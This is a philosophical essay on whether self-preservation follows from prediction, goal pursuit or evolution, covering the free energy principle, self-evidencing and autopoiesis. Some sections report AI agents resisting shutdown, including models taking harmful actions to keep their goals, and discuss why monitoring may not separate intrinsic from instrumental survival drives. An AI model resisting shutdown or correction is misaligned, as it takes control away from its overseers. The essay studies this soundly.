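# Does self-preservation follow from predictive agency, or only from evolution?

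## What it means to say that an agent preserves itself

Self-preservation is behaviour by which an agent protects its own existence. A deer runs from a wolf, and a person who hears a lorry steps back onto the kerb. Biologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about where this behaviour comes from. Some derive it from the mere fact that a thing persists and predicts its surroundings. Others derive it from the pursuit of goals, natural selection, or having a body that must keep rebuilding itself. The dispute matters for machines as well as animals, because an artificial agent can predict and pursue goals without having ancestors that struggled to survive.

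These answers differ considerably in strength. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, make the widest claim. They ask what things must do given that they exist, whereas many biological theories ask what things must do in order to exist. Their answer, the free energy principle, is that anything that stays distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were gathering evidence for its own existence. If that counts as self-preservation, everything that lasts preserves itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the weaker claim that agents with goals will tend to try to stay in existence, because doing so is useful for achieving almost any other goal. There are exceptions, such as an agent whose goal is not to exist. An evolutionary explanation is narrower still. Animals protect their lives because ancestors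 that did so left more offspring, which implies nothing about a system with a different history.

An agent that predicts well but does nothing to avoid its own destruction would refute the claim that all predictive agents preserve themselves. It would be only one more exception to the claim that they do so by default, and it would not surprise someone who thinks self-preservation comes only from evolution. It is hard to say whether anyone has built such an agent without first settling what "preserves itself" means, since the phrase has at least four meanings.

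### Four things under one name

One example is a battery-powered robot that fetches coffee in an office building. It has a camera, wheels, a charging dock by the kitchen and an off switch on its back. It plans each trip by predicting what will happen on each route it could take. Its designers gave it one goal, to bring coffee to the people who order it, and no instructions about looking after itself.

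Something persists if it continues to exist, whether or not it does anything to bring this about. A pebble persists, for example. We can test for persistence by checking later whether the thing is still there. The coffee robot passes this test even when it is switched off in a cupboard, so we learn very little from a pass.

Self-maintenance is more demanding, because activity inside the thing has to renew the parts and the boundary that make it up. The standard example is a living cell. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) quotes a description by the biologist Francisco Varela and his co-authors, in which metabolism produces the cell's boundary, and the components drift back into the molecular soup if that production stops. The test for self-maintenance is whether the thing eventually falls apart when its internal activity stops. A cell does, but the pebble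 has no such activity to stop, and the robot stays intact when switched off in its cupboard.

Recovery after a disturbance is too weak a test of self-preservation, because even pendulum clocks can pass it. Two clocks that hang from one movable beam can fall into step, and they will usually do so again after a small nudge. Kirchhoff and colleagues describe each clock as inferring, in a minimal sense, the state of the other. The thesis *Every body's gotta eat* argues that pendulums and people share this sort of stability, so it cannot explain why only a self-producing agent takes an active part in its own continuation. Kirchhoff and colleagues agree that the pendulums lack autonomy, but they attribute this to a lack of foresight rather than a lack of self-production.

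Self-preservation in the strict sense is behaviour that protects the agent's own continued existence and would change if the threats to it changed. One can test for this by introducing a new threat or moving an old one. A tortoise's shell protects the tortoise but fails the test, because it stays the same whatever the threat. Kirchhoff and colleagues give the example of a land animal beside a river in which it would drown. The animal keeps its distance from the bank, and if a flood moves the bank, one would expect the animal to move too. Passing the test is a matter of degree, since an agent may respond to some threats and not others. Many moths dive when they hear a hunting bat but fly into a candle flame.

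The robot can pass this test. If the door to the stairwell is open, a robot with a decent model of the building will take a longer route, because it can't deliver the coffee if it falls down the stairs. It doesn't need to value its own survival to do this.

A survival drive is a motive that values one's own continuation for itself and not for what it makes possible. Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, gives the contrast a mathematical form. An agent with continuation as its final goal acts so as to maximise the expected value of

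$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}[\text{alive}_t].$$

The bracketed term equals 1 at every time step at which the agent still exists and 0 afterwards, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. An agent for which continuation is merely a means maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward it collects at step $t$: in the robot's case, cups of coffee delivered.

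If the robot delivers one cup at every step for as long as it runs, the two sums are identical, and watching it cannot reveal which one it maximises. Altman concludes that external monitoring cannot reliably tell the two kinds of agent apart, because their behaviour can match in most environments. Their behaviour differs, however, if $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the robot must choose between burning out for good on one last delivery and staying switched on for ever in a building where nobody will order coffee again. The last delivery scores 1 on either sum. Staying on scores nothing in coffee, so a robot built only to deliver coffee makes the delivery. But in continued existence, staying on scores 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which comes to 10, so a robot with a survival drive stays on. The test for a survival drive is therefore to find a situation in which surviving serves no other goal, and to see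 whether the agent still gives up other rewards to survive.

Such situations are hard to arrange for an agent whose goals nobody knows, so Altman tries a method that does not need them. It feeds records of an agent's movements to a Boltzmann machine, a kind of neural network with hidden units, and computes an entropy over half of those units. Altman hypothesises that continuation leaves a more tightly coupled trace when it is a final goal than when it is an instrumental one. The method sorted the two kinds of agent without error in a small simulated grid world, where Altman had set the agents' goals, but it wrongly flagged 40 per cent of a set of high-entropy control agents. There is also reason to doubt that the entropy measures coupling, because the paper's energy function has no term that links one hidden unit to another. For a given input the units are therefore independent, and the entropy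 of half of them reflects how noisy each unit is, not how tightly they are coupled. For now the behavioural test looks better, though it is awkward to carry out.

Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes AI agents' reported resistance to shutdown to goal pursuit combined with tools and awareness of the situation, and denies that survival instincts cause it. That may well be right, but the experiments do not yet establish it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies and finds weak positive evidence of self-preservation, which cannot yet distinguish survival as a means from simpler patterns triggered by the scenario's design. One of the studies put 16 models into acute crises in which a harmful action was the only way to preserve their goals, so the models may just have been solving the problem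 in front of them. A machine could also have a survival drive without an evolutionary past. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that designers could build one in deliberately, perhaps only because they wanted a more human-like companion.

People have long conflated these meanings. The seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza claimed that each thing "strives to persevere in its being". *Striving* identifies the Stoic impulse to self-preservation as a precursor of this doctrine. Spinoza argued from the premise that only an external cause can destroy a thing, but lit candles and time bombs cast doubt on that premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Psychological Theory* (2001) adds that a thing that does not strive to destroy itself might still strive for something other than survival. The argument works best if striving means a kind of inertia,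 which is only persistence, but Spinoza's psychology requires that people actively try to stay alive.

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave the idea a mechanical form in 1948 with the homeostat, a machine of four connected units, each with a pivoted magnet. Whenever a magnet swung too far from the centre, a switch moved that unit's wiring to another of 25 settings with random values, and it kept switching until the magnets settled. Ashby likewise understood survival as keeping certain essential variables within limits. The homeostat could regain its balance even after he tied two magnets together, which he had not thought of when he built it, but it would not have acted to stop someone from unplugging it.

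### Which self?

The word "self" is also ambiguous. Its most obvious meaning is the body, though the body's edges are less clear than they look. Kirchhoff and colleagues describe living things as boundaries within boundaries, from the parts of a cell up to the organism and even some of its surroundings. The self could also be a pattern or model. They lean towards this view when they argue that the whole organism, including its body and habits, is a model of its world and doesn't merely have one. Or the self could be a goal, so that an agent continues as long as something pursues what it pursued. Evolutionary thinking suggests that the self is a lineage, the chain of ancestors and descendants to which the individual belongs.

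Suppose the coffee robot's frame is wearing out. Overnight, a technician copies its software, settings and memories exactly into a new frame of the same make, starts the copy, and scraps the old machine. The copy brings the coffee as usual the next morning. The robot has survived if the self is the pattern, but not if the self is the body. It has also survived if the self is the goal, but then the copy did not need to be exact, because a quite different machine with the same goal would have done as well. On the lineage view, the fate of the old machine hardly matters in itself. The line has as many robots as before, though keeping both would have been better.

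The choice among these candidates matters in practice because each implies different conduct from a robot that learns of the plan in advance. A robot that protects its body will resist. A robot that protects its pattern will cooperate, provided the technician checks the copy before scrapping the original. If only making coffee matters to the robot, it will accept a copy that has lost unrelated memories, as long as the copy still knows the route to the kitchen. A robot that protects its lineage will try to keep both machines running. Anyone who claims that agents of some kind must preserve themselves has to specify which of these they mean, because an argument that establishes one may not establish the others.

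### Prediction, surprise and selection

A generative model is a probability distribution over observations and their hidden causes, and it yields predictions. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a joint density over causes and consequences. Suppose the corridor floor is wet one day in ten. On a wet floor the robot's wheels slip with probability 0.8, and on a dry floor with probability 0.05. These three numbers make a small generative model. The overall probability of a slip is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125. The robot can also use the model to infer causes from effects. After a slip, the probability that the floor is wet rises from 0.1 to 0.08 / 0.125 = 0.64.

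Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability of a state or observation, so less probable events have higher surprisal. With logarithms to base 2, a slip has a surprisal of $-\log_2 0.125 = 3$ bits, and a trip without a slip has about 0.19 bits. *As One and Many* notes that nobody can compute surprisal exactly for most models of interest, so theorists work with an upper bound instead. Surprisal is not a feeling or a measure of harm. If the floor were always wet, a slip would have a surprisal of only 0.32 bits but would spill the same amount of coffee.

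Natural selection does not require prediction. It occurs when individuals differ, when offspring inherit the differences, and when some variants leave more offspring than others. For example, one animal in ten in a population might flee from predators, with 90 per cent of the fleers and 60 per cent of the others living to breed. If every survivor leaves the same number of young, and the young take after their parents, the share of fleers rises from 10 per cent to about 14 per cent in one generation, and to about 86 per cent in ten. No animal has to value its life for this to happen. Selection favours fleeing here because fleers leave more young. If timidity halved the number of young each surviving fleer left, fleeing would die out even though it still saved lives.

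Selection can also shape what a creature predicts. In the river example, Kirchhoff and colleagues imagine a curious animal that enters the water and drowns. After some generations of selection, its kind stays away from the bank because of a built-in expectation that creatures like them are not found in water. The animal then avoids the river by avoiding surprise, but selection supplied the expectation that makes the river surprising. It is not at all clear that prediction alone would have kept the animal out of the river, since a creature with no expectations about water would find the river just something new to explore.

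Here, a predictive agent is a system that has a generative model of the results of its own actions and uses the model's predictions to choose what to do. A weather-forecasting program is not one, because it predicts storms but doesn't act on its predictions. A simple thermostat acts, but it has no model of what would happen if it acted otherwise. Friston and colleagues draw a similar line between "inert" particles, whose insides can look as if they track the outside world but cannot act on it, and "active" ones. Kirchhoff and colleagues likewise require any organism that has to adapt to a changing environment to have a model that covers its own actions.

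Some definitions of agency are looser. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, counts a system as an agent if it acts as if it were trying to steer the world in a particular direction. *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* takes up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that an agent is anything that is easier to predict by crediting it with beliefs and desires. The coffee robot qualifies under all of these definitions, and none of them mentions survival. This report needs a definition that leaves survival out, because including it would settle by definition whether predictive agents preserve themselves.

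## The view that to exist is to gather evidence for oneself

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, starts with a thing that already exists and asks how it must behave. If his answer, the free energy principle, is right, then anything that exists preserves itself in some sense, even if it has no goals or evolutionary ancestors. Friston and colleagues call the principle almost tautological and compare it to the principle of least action in mechanics. No throw of a ball could refute least action, but a physicist who knows the ball's mass and the forces on it can use the principle to work out where the ball will go. On their view, the free energy principle likewise becomes a testable theory once someone adds a model of a particular organism or machine. Without such a model, the principle can be judged only by whether its derivation is sound.

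### From random motion to surprisal

The derivation begins with a system whose state changes partly by rule and partly at random:

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + \omega.$$

Here $\dot{x}$ is the rate at which the state $x$ changes. The flow $f(x)$ is the part of the change that depends on the current state. The other part, $\omega$, is random noise with mean zero and covariance $2\Gamma$, so $\Gamma$ measures the strength of the noise. Physicists call this a Langevin equation. It first described the jostling of small grains in a liquid, and Friston and colleagues choose it because it also yields much of quantum, statistical and classical mechanics.

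Because of the noise, we can't predict exactly which state a system will be in later, but we can predict how likely each state is. If ten thousand copies of the system start in different states, the Fokker–Planck equation describes how they spread out or bunch up over time. Their distribution may eventually settle into a fixed shape, called the steady-state density, $p(x)$, even though each copy keeps moving between states.

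Friston and colleagues hold that while a thing exists, the probability density over its states does not change. This means that it has characteristic states and keeps returning to them. The temperature of a living human body, for example, varies a little but stays near 37°C. Organisms grow and age, so they fit this description only roughly, but the fit is good over an hour or a day.

Once there is a steady-state density, every state has a surprisal, $S(x) = -\ln p(x)$, here with natural logarithms. One can picture surprisal as a landscape in which the most typical states lie at the bottom of a valley. A standard result, the Helmholtz decomposition, splits the flow into two parts:

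$$f(x) = Q\,\nabla S(x) - \Gamma\,\nabla S(x).$$

The gradient $\nabla S$ points straight uphill, so the term with $-\Gamma$ runs downhill, towards more typical states. The matrix $Q$ is antisymmetric, so it turns the gradient sideways, and the first term carries the system round the valley at a constant height. (If $Q$ varies from place to place, the equation needs a correction term.) Biological rhythms are a natural example of this circulation, because the body passes repeatedly through the same series of equally typical states. Friston and colleagues compare the circulation to stirring coffee, which helps the sugar to spread.

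A system with only one variable has no room to circulate, so only the descent remains. Let $x$ be the number of degrees by which a person's temperature differs from normal, and measure time in hours. Suppose that the flow is $f(x) = -2x$ and the noise strength is 0.5. Someone who is one degree too warm then cools, on average, at two degrees an hour. In the steady state, the flow gathers the copies towards the middle exactly as fast as the noise spreads them out, which means that

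$$f(x)\,p(x) = \Gamma\,\frac{dp}{dx}.$$

The solution is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a mean of zero and a variance of 0.25, so the temperature is usually within about half a degree of normal. Its surprisal is $2x^2$ plus a constant, which has a slope of $4x$. At $x = 1$ the slope is 4, and

$$-\Gamma\,\frac{dS}{dx} = -0.5 \times 4 = -2 = f(1).$$

This is the flow we started with. As body temperature returns to normal, its surprisal also falls, and nothing in the body has to calculate a probability. The flow and the noise fully determine the surprisal of each temperature. If the noise strength doubles to 1, the variance doubles to 0.5 and the slope at $x = 1$ falls to 2, but the flow there, which is minus the noise strength times the slope, is still $-1 \times 2 = -2$. A cup of coffee cooling in a draughty room obeys an equation of much the same form, with room temperature as its typical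 state. If the body avoids surprise in this sense, then so does the coffee.

### Boundaries and beliefs

Evidence must be held by something and be about something. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, Friston (2019) attempts what he jokingly calls a theory of every "thing". He defines a thing by its Markov blanket, a set of states that statistically separates the states inside the thing from those outside it. The blanket consists of sensory states, which internal states do not influence, and active states, which external states do not influence. In a single-celled organism, the sensory states might be the states of the cell's surface, and the active states might be those of the protein filaments beneath it that change the cell's shape. The internal states would then be those of the rest of the cell, and the external states those of its surroundings.

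The separation has an exact meaning. If $\mu$ stands for the internal states, $\eta$ for the external states and $b$ for the blanket, then

$$p(\mu, \eta \mid b) = p(\mu \mid b)\,p(\eta \mid b).$$

Someone who knew the exact state of the blanket would learn nothing more about the surrounding fluid by looking inside the cell. Friston and colleagues derive this from the absence of direct influence between inside and outside, and from some restrictions on the circulating part of the flow. Blankets can nest inside one another. In his monograph, Friston describes things at smaller and smaller scales, from a solar system, in which a planet is a single body, to a city on the planet and then to a commuter's brain and its cells.

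The inside and outside are still correlated because both are linked to the blanket. Suppose that when most of a cell's receptors are occupied, the sugar outside averages 10 units and an enzyme inside averages 3. When few are occupied, the sugar averages 2 units and the enzyme 1. An enzyme level of 3 then corresponds to a range of likely sugar concentrations around 10, and a level of 1 to a range around 2. More generally, each typical internal state corresponds to a probability distribution over external states. Friston calls this distribution a belief, in a technical sense that does not require the cell to think.

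This reading rests on a definition. Friston and colleagues stipulate that the most likely internal state stands for the distribution of external states, given the sensory states. They also point out that the set-up is symmetrical, so one could swap the labels "inside" and "outside" and describe the surroundings as tracking the cell.

Variational free energy combines surprisal with the accuracy of the belief:

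$$F = S(\pi) + D\big[\,q(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta \mid \pi)\,\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the thing's own states (its internal states and its blanket). The belief is $q(\eta)$, and $p(\eta \mid \pi)$ is the distribution that a perfect reasoner would hold. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the belief is from that ideal. It is zero if the two match and positive otherwise, so free energy is never less than surprisal.

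The coffee robot's wet floor gives a small example. A slip has a surprisal of 3 bits and raises the correct probability of a wet floor from 0.1 to 0.64. Suppose the robot slips but leaves its belief at 0.1. The divergence is

$$0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.64} + 0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.36} \approx 0.92 \text{ bits},$$

so the free energy is about 3.92 bits. If the robot raises its belief to 0.64, the divergence disappears and the free energy falls to 3 bits. It can't fall any further by a change of mind, because the robot has in fact slipped. To get below 3 bits, the robot has to do something that changes what it observes next, such as take a drier corridor. Kirchhoff and colleagues draw the same line between perception, which can only reduce the divergence, and action, which can only change the surprisal.

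One might wonder why anyone bothers with free energy when surprisal seems to be the quantity that matters. The reason is computational. To find the surprisal of a slip, the robot has to add up the probabilities of all the ways in which a slip could happen. That is easy with two kinds of floor but hopeless with billions of combinations of causes. Free energy can also take the form

$$F = \sum_{\eta} q(\eta)\log_2\frac{q(\eta)}{p(\eta,\text{slip})},$$

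which needs only the belief and the joint probability of each cause with the slip. In the example those joint probabilities are 0.08 for a wet floor and 0.045 for a dry one, and the formula again gives 3.92 bits, without the total of 0.125 ever entering the sum. With many causes, one can choose a simple form of belief that keeps this sum manageable.

In statistics, a model's evidence is the probability it gives to the observed data. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability, so lower surprisal means more evidence. Friston treats a thing's own steady-state density as the generative model. States typical of a thing are therefore evidence for it, much as a temperature of 37°C is what one would expect to find if a living human were present. Anything that keeps returning to its typical states keeps producing evidence that a thing of its kind exists. Internal and active states both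 descend the same quantity, so the internal states look as if they are perceiving, and the active states look as if they are bringing about the expected sensations. Friston calls this second activity active inference.

Friston and colleagues call it disingenuous to say that the principle explains why living things resist decay. The second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder increases, applies to closed systems, whereas organisms exchange matter and energy with their surroundings. The derivation also holds for very disordered things, so it covers a candle flame as well as a person. To derive something lifelike, they also assume that random fluctuations in the thing's own states average out, as they tend to in large things, so that it responds predictably to its surroundings. From this they derive things that appear to plan by comparing the expected free energy of different courses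 of action.

They also run the argument in reverse, by writing down a generative model and calculating how something with that model would move. In one simulation, a jointed arm's model predicts that a succession of points will attract its finger. Forces at the joints cancel any difference between predicted and sensed movement, and the finger traces something like handwriting, with shapes resembling the letters j and a. The arm produces evidence that it is a thing that writes. Nothing in its model concerns the arm's survival, and with a different model it would have kept up some other activity.

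### Hohwy's argument from the concept of existence

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy, of Monash University, named the idea "self-evidencing". He explains in *The self-evidencing brain* (2016) that he borrowed the term from the philosopher of science Carl Hempel. Suppose you find a footprint in fresh snow. The hypothesis that somebody walked past explains the footprint, and the footprint may be the only evidence that anybody did. This kind of reasoning is ordinary and respectable, though it looks circular. Hohwy puts the brain's model of the world in the place of the hypothesis. The model explains the sensory input, and the input it explains well is evidence for the model. If the agent is such a model, as he later argues, then an agent that keeps explaining its sensory input well is gathering evidence for itself.

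Hohwy first presented this view as an empirical theory about brains. *The self-evidencing brain* assumes that the brain works by minimising its prediction errors, and cites support from neuroimaging, computational and perceptual studies. Hohwy's *The Neural Organ Explains the Mind* calls the free energy principle "hostage to empirical fortune". His later work treats the view as knowable by reasoning alone. *The self-evidencing agent* (2026) contrasts two roads to the idea. On the low road, researchers study perception, attention and action one after another and keep finding predictive mechanisms. They may well conclude that some organisms evolved these mechanisms because they were useful. On the high road, which Hohwy takes, one starts with what it means for a self-organising thing to exist and works out the consequences.

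Hohwy argues in *Conscious self-evidencing* that a self-organising system exists in so far as it is likely to be found in some states and unlikely to be found in others. Because the world around it changes, the system has to act to stay in the likely states. These are by definition the states one would expect of such a system, so staying in them means avoiding surprising ones.

However, the system cannot directly check how surprising a sensory input is, because that would require knowing in advance which of an indefinite number of possible states it was supposed to occupy. It can instead assess free energy, which depends on its model and its input. By keeping free energy low, it keeps surprise low and so maximises the evidence for its model. Hohwy calls this a transcendental argument, an argument about the conditions that make something possible.

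Hohwy concludes that self-evidencing is not an evolved function. If every self-organising thing that exists is self-evidencing, it makes no sense to say that some organisms evolved the trait for its benefits and others did not. Evolution could still explain why a fish expects water and a mouse expects air, or why brains make predictions by one mechanism and not another. But if Hohwy is right, evolution does not explain why living things keep within their expected bounds at all.

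I would most question the inference that a system which cannot check its surprise must be assessing free energy instead. The body in the one-variable example returned to its normal temperature without assessing anything.

Hohwy would presumably reply that a system in a changeable world needs something more flexible than a fixed pull towards the middle. That is plausible for animals but less obviously true of everything that exists.

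Hohwy adds that whether the principle applies to a given system can depend on how one describes that system, and that the principle is not a law of nature covering everything in some domain. This caveat protects the argument from counterexamples, but it also limits what one can infer from it. If the coffee robot drives straight down the stairs, Hohwy could answer that it is not a self-organising system in the relevant sense, or that the bottom of the stairs is among the states its model leads it to expect. To infer from the principle that the robot will avoid the stairs, one would first have to show that the principle applies to the robot, and then find out which states it expects.

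Hohwy does not derive a survival drive either. *Conscious self-evidencing* argues that a system can be self-evidencing without being conscious, so such a system need not feel any wish to live. In *The self-evidencing agent* he adds that value and ethics cannot arise from self-evidencing alone. The "self" in the term refers primarily to the circle in which a model explains an observation that then supports the model. The pattern is closer to what he has in mind than the body, the goal or the lineage.

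### Clocks and creatures that plan

If pendulum clocks and people both gather evidence for themselves, the idea may be too broad to explain what is special about people. Kirchhoff and colleagues raise this worry and answer it by distinguishing mere active inference from adaptive active inference.

Two pendulum clocks on a movable beam illustrate mere active inference. The beam serves as the Markov blanket between them. Once one knows how the beam is moving, the motion of one pendulum gives no further information about the other, and if someone clamps the beam, the clocks can no longer synchronize. While the beam is free, one can work out the state of either pendulum from the state of the other. "Inference" here means only this shared information. Each clock's next movement depends only on the present state of the system, so the clock cannot prepare for anything.

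Adaptive active inference requires a generative model of the consequences of one's own future acts. A system with such a model can compare courses of action before taking any, and choose the one with the lowest expected free energy. Kirchhoff and colleagues imagine pendulums that can jump from beam to beam. Such a pendulum would look for beams whose tiny movements revealed another pendulum further along, which would require a model that included other pendulums. Their land animal beside the river likewise cannot find out what falling in is like without falling in, so it has to rely on a prediction.

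This distinction matters for self-preservation because an adaptive system can respond to a threat in advance, whereas a clock can only recover from a nudge after it happens. But the ability to look ahead doesn't determine what the system treats as a threat. The animal by the river still needs to expect that its kind stays on dry land, and that expectation comes from natural selection.

Kirchhoff and colleagues bring selection under the principle too, by describing it as a form of Bayesian model selection. The earlier example of animals that flee from predators shows how this can work. Treat fleeing as a hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.1, its initial share of the population, and the survival rates of 0.9 for fleers and 0.6 for the rest as the probabilities of the data. Bayes' rule then gives

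$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.6} \approx 0.14,$$

which is exactly the share of fleers in the next generation. So a supporter of the free energy principle can accept that selection made animals cautious, and describe selection as inference on a longer timescale. The new description doesn't make the history dispensable, however. An agent that someone built last week has no ancestors whose deaths could have given it an expectation about rivers, and would have to get one from its designers or from what it learns.

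The authors add, somewhat playfully, that the ultimate aim of an adaptive system is to become a pendulum, in a world so predictable that it no longer has to wonder what to do. Their example is the sea squirt, which is said to eat its own brain after attaching itself to a suitable spot. This is consistent with the model preserving itself because, on their view, the whole animal is the model, so losing the brain simplifies the model without ending it.

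### How much "as if" allows

The literature on the free energy principle often uses phrases like "as if" and "appears to". Friston, in *The Physics of 'As If'*, explains that they mark a mathematical equivalence that can be interpreted in several ways. He gives the example of an astronomer predicting the moon's orbit. The moon moves as if it were a sphere with only a position and a velocity, and Friston counts this description as exact at that scale, though someone who wants to land there needs to know about the craters. He argues that the activity of large populations of neurons can likewise be described exactly as inference, even though the description leaves out what individual cells are doing. The mathematics behind "as if" can therefore be exact without showing that inference is the only correct interpretation, or the best one.

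Friston and colleagues try to show that inference is more than an "as if" description. They show that, under certain assumptions, a thing's most likely path is the same as that of a Bayesian filter, which engineers use to estimate hidden quantities from noisy measurements. This strengthens the case that the inside of a thing tracks its outside, but it does little to show that the thing protects itself, since a filter can track a hurricane without doing anything to avoid it.

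The most careful statement of the principle is in a reply to critics, *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020). They first put it informally: "anything that exists is actively seeking evidence for its existence". Their milder technical version is that anything that reaches a steady state of the right kind "can be construed as" performing an elementary sort of Bayesian inference. They deny that the principle amounts to the claim that such things minimise variational free energy. Apart from any circulation, a thing's average motion runs downhill on surprisal. Free energy is surprisal plus a divergence, so the two have the same slope only if the divergence is the same everywhere, whatever its size. They concede that nothing guarantees this.

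In its technical form, then, Friston's claim is about how one can describe things that persist. It does not imply that they would act differently if the threats to them changed. Hohwy makes a stronger claim about a narrower class, self-organising systems that act. He argues that their internal states and actions serve to maximise the evidence for their own existence. Even so, these systems maintain whatever their model leads them to expect.

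Kirchhoff and colleagues come closest to describing self-preservation in the strict sense. They argue that an organism must avoid boundaries such as the riverbank to stay alive, and that it can do so only if it can predict the results of its own actions. On this argument, creatures in a changing world need foresight to survive, but it does not follow that a creature or machine with foresight will use it to survive.

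## The view that only self-producing bodies have survival at stake

Some philosophers and biologists think that foresight alone cannot produce self-preservation, because a system can have foresight and still have nothing to lose. A living body's survival is at stake because its parts break down quickly and it lasts only by continually rebuilding them. On this view, survival matters to a bacterium, which would fall apart without its own activity, but not to a weather-forecasting program, however good its forecasts are.

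### From metabolism to concern

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, set out the basic idea in the 1960s. A stone stays the same stone by keeping the same matter, whereas an animal keeps its form while its matter constantly changes as it eats, breathes and excretes. Jonas saw a kind of freedom in this, since an animal's identity does not depend on any particular atoms. But unlike a stone, an animal needs to keep taking in new matter, or it dies. He concluded that even the simplest organism has a concern for its own existence. This conclusion goes well beyond the chemistry, and his successors have tried to fill in the missing steps.

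In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described this organisation without referring to concern. They called a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if its processes make the components that carry out those processes and also separate the system from its surroundings. Their model case was the living cell, whose metabolism makes the cell's boundary. The definition is all-or-nothing. Until it starts to die, a cell drifting towards a poison produces itself just as fully as one swimming away. The definition alone therefore gives no basis for saying that the drifting cell is doing badly.

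The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo tried to close this gap in 2005 with the concept of adaptivity, which Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese adopt in *The Problem of Meaning* (2022). Every organism has a boundary of viability, beyond which it cannot survive. An adaptive system can tell, at least in some circumstances, whether it is moving towards that boundary or away from it, and corrects its course before reaching it. The classic example is a bacterium that swims towards compounds it can metabolise and away from ones that inhibit its metabolism.

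A network of processes is precarious if each process would break down without the support of others in the network. An organism has a boundary of viability because it is precarious, and adaptivity is its ability to stay inside that boundary.

A cell can be precarious without being adaptive, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a cell loses 10 per cent of its enzymes every hour and can replace them only when it has food, and that with less than half its enzymes it can no longer repair its membrane, so the rest leak out. After three hours without food it has 73 per cent of its enzymes left and will recover if food arrives. After seven hours it has 48 per cent, and food can no longer save it. If the nearest food is two hours' swim away, the cell has to set off within about four and a half hours, when it still has 62 per cent of its enzymes and everything works. A cell that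 stays where it is is just as precarious as one that leaves in time, but only the one that leaves is adaptive and preserves itself in the strict sense.

### Why Nave rejects stability

The philosopher Kathryn Nave, of the University of Edinburgh, has used this line of thought to criticize the free energy principle, first in her doctoral thesis, *Every body's gotta eat*, and then in her book *A Drive to Survive* (2025). In the book, she takes Friston's central claim to be that a living system survives by consistently showing the same "most likely" pattern of activity. She thinks this describes a machine better than an organism.

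Organisms can survive changing almost everything about themselves. A caterpillar becomes a butterfly, with a different body, diet and way of moving. In the podcast interview *BI 242 Kathryn Nave* (Brain Inspired, 2026), Nave recalls a passage in the free energy literature that equates phase transitions with the death of the organism, and she calls this clearly untrue. A theory of life has to explain what lasts through such a change and makes it an adaptation, which a list of unchanging features cannot do. A defender of the free energy principle could widen the set of typical states to include both the caterpillar and the butterfly, if the mathematics, which assumes a steady state, allows it. Nave answers that we learn nothing new from a formalism flexible enough to describe anything after the event.

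Nave also argues that living things depend on variation. Certain surface-dwelling fish normally grow complete eyes, but some carry mutations favouring eye loss that stay hidden until the fish are in cave water. These mutations leave part of the population ready for life in the dark. Nave infers that a biological system should tolerate as much variability as it can, whereas a regulator would try to suppress it. The fish support this better for populations than for individuals, because a fish in sunlit water gains nothing from a hidden mutation that might one day help its descendants in a cave.

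Nave accepts that bodies regulate themselves. Some things have to stay stable enough for the rest to change, and most animals are fairly stable most of the time. She thinks this stability is produced by many volatile parts that constrain one another, so an explanation of life cannot start from it.

### Closure of constraints

Her own account begins with what a part does for the other parts, an idea she takes from the theoretical biologists and philosophers Maël Montévil, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio. In this account, a constraint is a structure that limits how a process can run, and thereby makes something happen that otherwise would not. Hot gas expands in every direction, but a cylinder confines it so that it pushes a piston. Enzymes are constraints too, because they steer chemical reactions and speed them up.

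A constraint has to stay the same for as long as the process takes, but it need not last for ever. An enzyme comes through a single reaction unchanged and still wears out over hours or days, so something has to replace it. Let $C_1 \to C_2$ mean that $C_1$ constrains a process that builds or repairs $C_2$. A set of constraints is closed if every member has at least one arrow coming in from another member and at least one going out to another member. In a much simplified cell with only two constraints, the arrows are

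$$\text{enzymes} \to \text{membrane} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{membrane} \to \text{enzymes},$$

because the enzymes guide the reactions that make the membrane, and the membrane holds together the ingredients from which the cell makes new enzymes. The cell still has to take in energy and matter from outside. Closure concerns only which parts renew which.

A thermostat has no such loop. In an old-fashioned one, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a circuit, which turns on the boiler. The strip constrains the current, and the current controls the heating, but no part of this process builds or repairs the strip, which was made in a factory. If the power goes out for a week in January, the room may fall to 6°C, but the strip will be undamaged, and the room will return to 20°C once the power is back. A cell that stops making enzymes for a week, however, may have broken down too far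 to restart.

The thermostat is simple, and a cold room does it no harm, so *Every body's gotta eat* also considers a much more sophisticated regulator whose own operation depends on its success. This is the control centre near Reading that balances Britain's electricity grid. The centre keeps the power lines at 400 kilovolts. It forecasts demand and the weather, and it acts in advance, for instance by having a Welsh power station release water from a mountain reservoir. It also runs on electricity, so if it failed to prevent a blackout, it would stop working once its backup generators ran out. Nave still thinks it has nothing at stake, because its transistors and copper wires would stay intact after it stopped, and it could carry on as before when the power returned. In a cell, by contrast, the parts themselves would not continue to exist without the cell's activity.

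This is also why Nave rejects the usual definition of autonomy among Di Paolo's followers, which requires only a closed loop of precarious processes. A solar-powered robot that moves towards sunlight to recharge would meet that definition. The water cycle, in which evaporation and rainfall sustain each other, arguably would too, although few people now think the weather has aims.

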